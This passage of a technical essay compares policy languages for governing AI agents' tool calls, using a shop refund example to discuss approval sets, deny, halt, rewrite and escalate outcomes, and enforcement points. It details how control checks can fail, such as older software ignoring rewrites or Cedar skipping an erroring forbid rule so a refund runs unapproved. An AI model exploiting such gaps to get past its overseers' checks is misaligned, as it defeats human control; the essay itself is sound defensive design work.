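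2. Otherwise, start with S = N. For each approval in turn, ask for the answer without it. If the answer is still allow, remove that approval from S permanently.
3. Request the approvals that remain in S. If none remain, the outcome is allow.

This takes n + 1 questions for n kinds of approval. Every approval left in S is necessary. Removing it from an earlier, larger set led to a deny, so removing it from S must too.

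Suppose a disputed €900 refund needs either the finance director's approval or the approval of both the manager and the fraud desk. The result depends on the order of removal.

| Order in which the enforcement point tries removals | Answers | Approvals to request |
|---|---|---|
| manager, fraud desk, director | allow, allow, deny | director |
| director, manager, fraud desk | allow, deny, deny | manager and fraud desk |

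Either result is sufficient, so the shop should begin by removing the approvals of the people it least wants to interrupt. Finding the smallest set of approvals may require trying all 2ⁿ combinations. The removals have to be permanent, because if the enforcement point restored each approval before removing the next, all three answers would be allow, and it would wrongly conclude that nobody had to approve.

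N can also include missing facts. If a refund needs both the manager's approval and the warehouse's scan, the procedure returns both requirements, whereas a ranking of confirm and defer would return only one. The scan might later show that the parcel is empty, but the final evaluation would detect that.

The assumption that more approvals never hurt can be false. Suppose the shop forbids any refund approved by the employee who made the original sale. If N includes that employee's approval, the first answer is deny, and the enforcement point refuses a refund that the manager could have approved. The enforcement point should exclude ineligible approvers before asking.

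### What yes and no cannot carry

Other outcomes can also be turned into Boolean questions. For halt, the enforcement point can query after a deny whether the run may continue. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a similar division, in which the policy engine determines whether an action may proceed and a separate kill switch, checked on every authorisation, stops an agent at its next action. For redact, the enforcement point can query field by field whether the agent may read the value.

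Rewrite is harder, because a Boolean policy can only test a replacement that something else supplies. For a simple cap, the enforcement point could search for the largest amount the policy allows. Finding that amount to the cent would take about 17 yes-or-no questions if it is below €900. But the answers would not show whether the shop wants to pay the lower amount or refuse the refund. And if an email contains a card number, the policy can accept a version with a token in its place, but the enforcement point can't learn how to create the token from yes-or-no answers. An approval deadline and the message to the approver also have to come from outside the policy.

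Privacy is one reason to keep some rewrites out of the decision point. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a system must also determine how much of a call's arguments to send for evaluation, and that denying by default doesn't limit how much is sent. A decision point that replaces card numbers with tokens has to receive the card numbers first. If the enforcement point replaces them before requesting a decision, the decision point never receives them.

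### Pausing forever

To show that the six primitives include what existing engines do, Tallam considers a system that checks calls only at action commit and can only allow them or "pause indefinitely". Tallam claims this system is "observationally equivalent" to a Boolean evaluator at the request boundary. For a single refund, the payment system receives the same thing whether the call is denied or paused forever, and no money moves.

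An endless pause affects the agent differently from a deny. After a deny, the agent can still email the customer. During an endless pause, it is still waiting for a result, so it never calls the email tool and the customer hears nothing. In this respect, an endless pause is closer to a halt than to a deny. An operator who has waited an hour also can't tell an endless pause from a slow check.

The claim holds only if "equivalent" refers to whether a particular call reaches its tool. A company that converted its existing policies this way would turn every refusal into a stuck run. Tallam's modify is a better translation because it could replace the forbidden refund with a harmless call that returns the refusal message.

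Tallam then lists narrow, modify, defer and rollback as the primitives that Boolean engines lack. The list omits escalate, although Tallam writes in the introduction that a Boolean evaluator cannot express sending a decision to a human. The two-question method supports the list without escalate.

### Whether six are enough

One way to test Tallam's informal claim that the six primitives are complete is to compare them with control actions from another design. Sharma and Shah list six responses to the system's confidence in its evidence. One is to proceed, and the table compares the other five with Tallam's primitives.

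| Response | Nearest of Tallam's primitives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| proceed with warning | modify, applied to the tool's response | a warning before the call runs |
| retry | rollback, after which the agent tries again | the same call, repeated without undoing anything |
| fallback | modify, applied to the plan | nothing, if the rule may substitute another provider |
| escalate | escalate | nothing |
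| terminate | a pause that is never lifted | an end to the run, and any clean-up |

Retry and terminate are the clearest gaps. Tallam could reply that a retry is an operational matter rather than a policy decision, but the completeness claim has little content if every counterexample can be reclassified this way.

The claim is also easy to satisfy for a single call, because modify accepts any rewriting function. Leaving the call unchanged allows it, replacing it with a harmless call and a refusal message denies it, and changing the response redacts it. A language whose only outcome was "run this program" would be even more complete, but readers would learn very little from its rules.

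Oswal and Cadeddu make a more modest claim for their five primitives, which are functions of a governance system, such as identity and attestation, rather than outcomes. They argue that each is necessary but explicitly do not claim that there are no others. It would be somewhat difficult to show that every outcome in Tallam's set is necessary, because pause and defer largely overlap.

### What each choice costs

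Suppose the shop has separate agents for web chat, telephone and the back office, each with its own enforcement point. If the language returns only allow and deny, all three can use the same rules immediately, but the shop has to program the approval process three times. One version might ask the manager about a €150 refund while another refuses it. If the language includes confirm, the rule returns the same outcome everywhere, but every enforcement point has to support it.

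Older software is a greater danger. Suppose the shop adds its first rewrite rule while the telephone agent's enforcement point still runs last year's version. If the answer is "true, with the amount changed to €500" and the old program reads only "true", it pays the full €900. The shop can avoid this by answering "false, but €500 would be allowed", which puts the stricter answer in the part that every program reads. A newer program can then submit the smaller refund, and an older one refuses the request. McGuinness's profile protects the confirm outcome in the same way.

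Policy files can cause the same problem. Microsoft's draft requires engines to ignore unknown fields silently when they load a policy. If a later version added an `approvers` field to rules that allow an action, an older engine would ignore it and let the refund run without approval. A new action name would probably be safer, because the draft requires the engine to deny the refund when it cannot load the policy.

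The Boolean encoding usually fails safely. An enforcement point built without support for the fraud desk's approval cannot supply it, so the decision stays deny. But Cedar skips any policy whose evaluation causes an error, including a forbid policy. If the shop writes "forbid unless `context.fraud_approved`" and an old program leaves that attribute out, Cedar skips the prohibition and may allow the refund. The rule should first test whether the attribute exists, or the shop should make the approval a condition of the permit policy.

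AuthZEN also lets an enforcement point list its capabilities in a request, and *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026) specifies how enforcement and decision points discover each other's capabilities. If an enforcement point doesn't support rewriting a call, the decision point could then deny the call instead. But the same refund can then get different decisions depending on which agent requests it, so the shop has to test each combination.

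Testing is easier when the rules determine the outcome. Fatmi's design can replay old calls against a new policy without running the agent again. If the shop lowered its approval threshold from €100 to €80, a replay of last month's refunds would show how many more requests the manager would have received. With the Boolean encoding, the replay needs two questions per refund. If the threshold is in the enforcement point's code, the replay shows no change.

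These drawbacks are a reason to split the work between the rules and the surrounding program. The rules should determine which calls need approval, either by returning confirm or by checking for an approval. The program can handle screens, messages and waiting, which differ between a chat window and a telephone line.

Rewrites also affect what the shop can prove from its rules. Suppose it wants to guarantee that it never refunds more than €100 without the manager's approval. Amazon designed Cedar so that an automated solver can check such statements for every possible request, and the two policies above would pass. But if the enforcement point adds €20 for shipping after Cedar has allowed a €100 refund, the shop pays €120 without approval. The proof about the rules is still correct, but it doesn't cover the added €20, so the analysis has to include the code that adds the shipping.

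The shop can keep that analysis small by running a plain allow-or-deny check on the final call immediately before the tool runs. The analyst then has to verify only where the value of `approved` comes from and that nothing changes the call after the check. A fault elsewhere in the approval code could delay or lose a refund, but it could not cause one that the rules forbid to be paid. IETF's *EP Enforcement Point* (2026), a working draft, sets requirements for the component that performs this check without defining a rule language. The component must refuse in uncertain cases, accept a one-time approval only once, and issue receipts.
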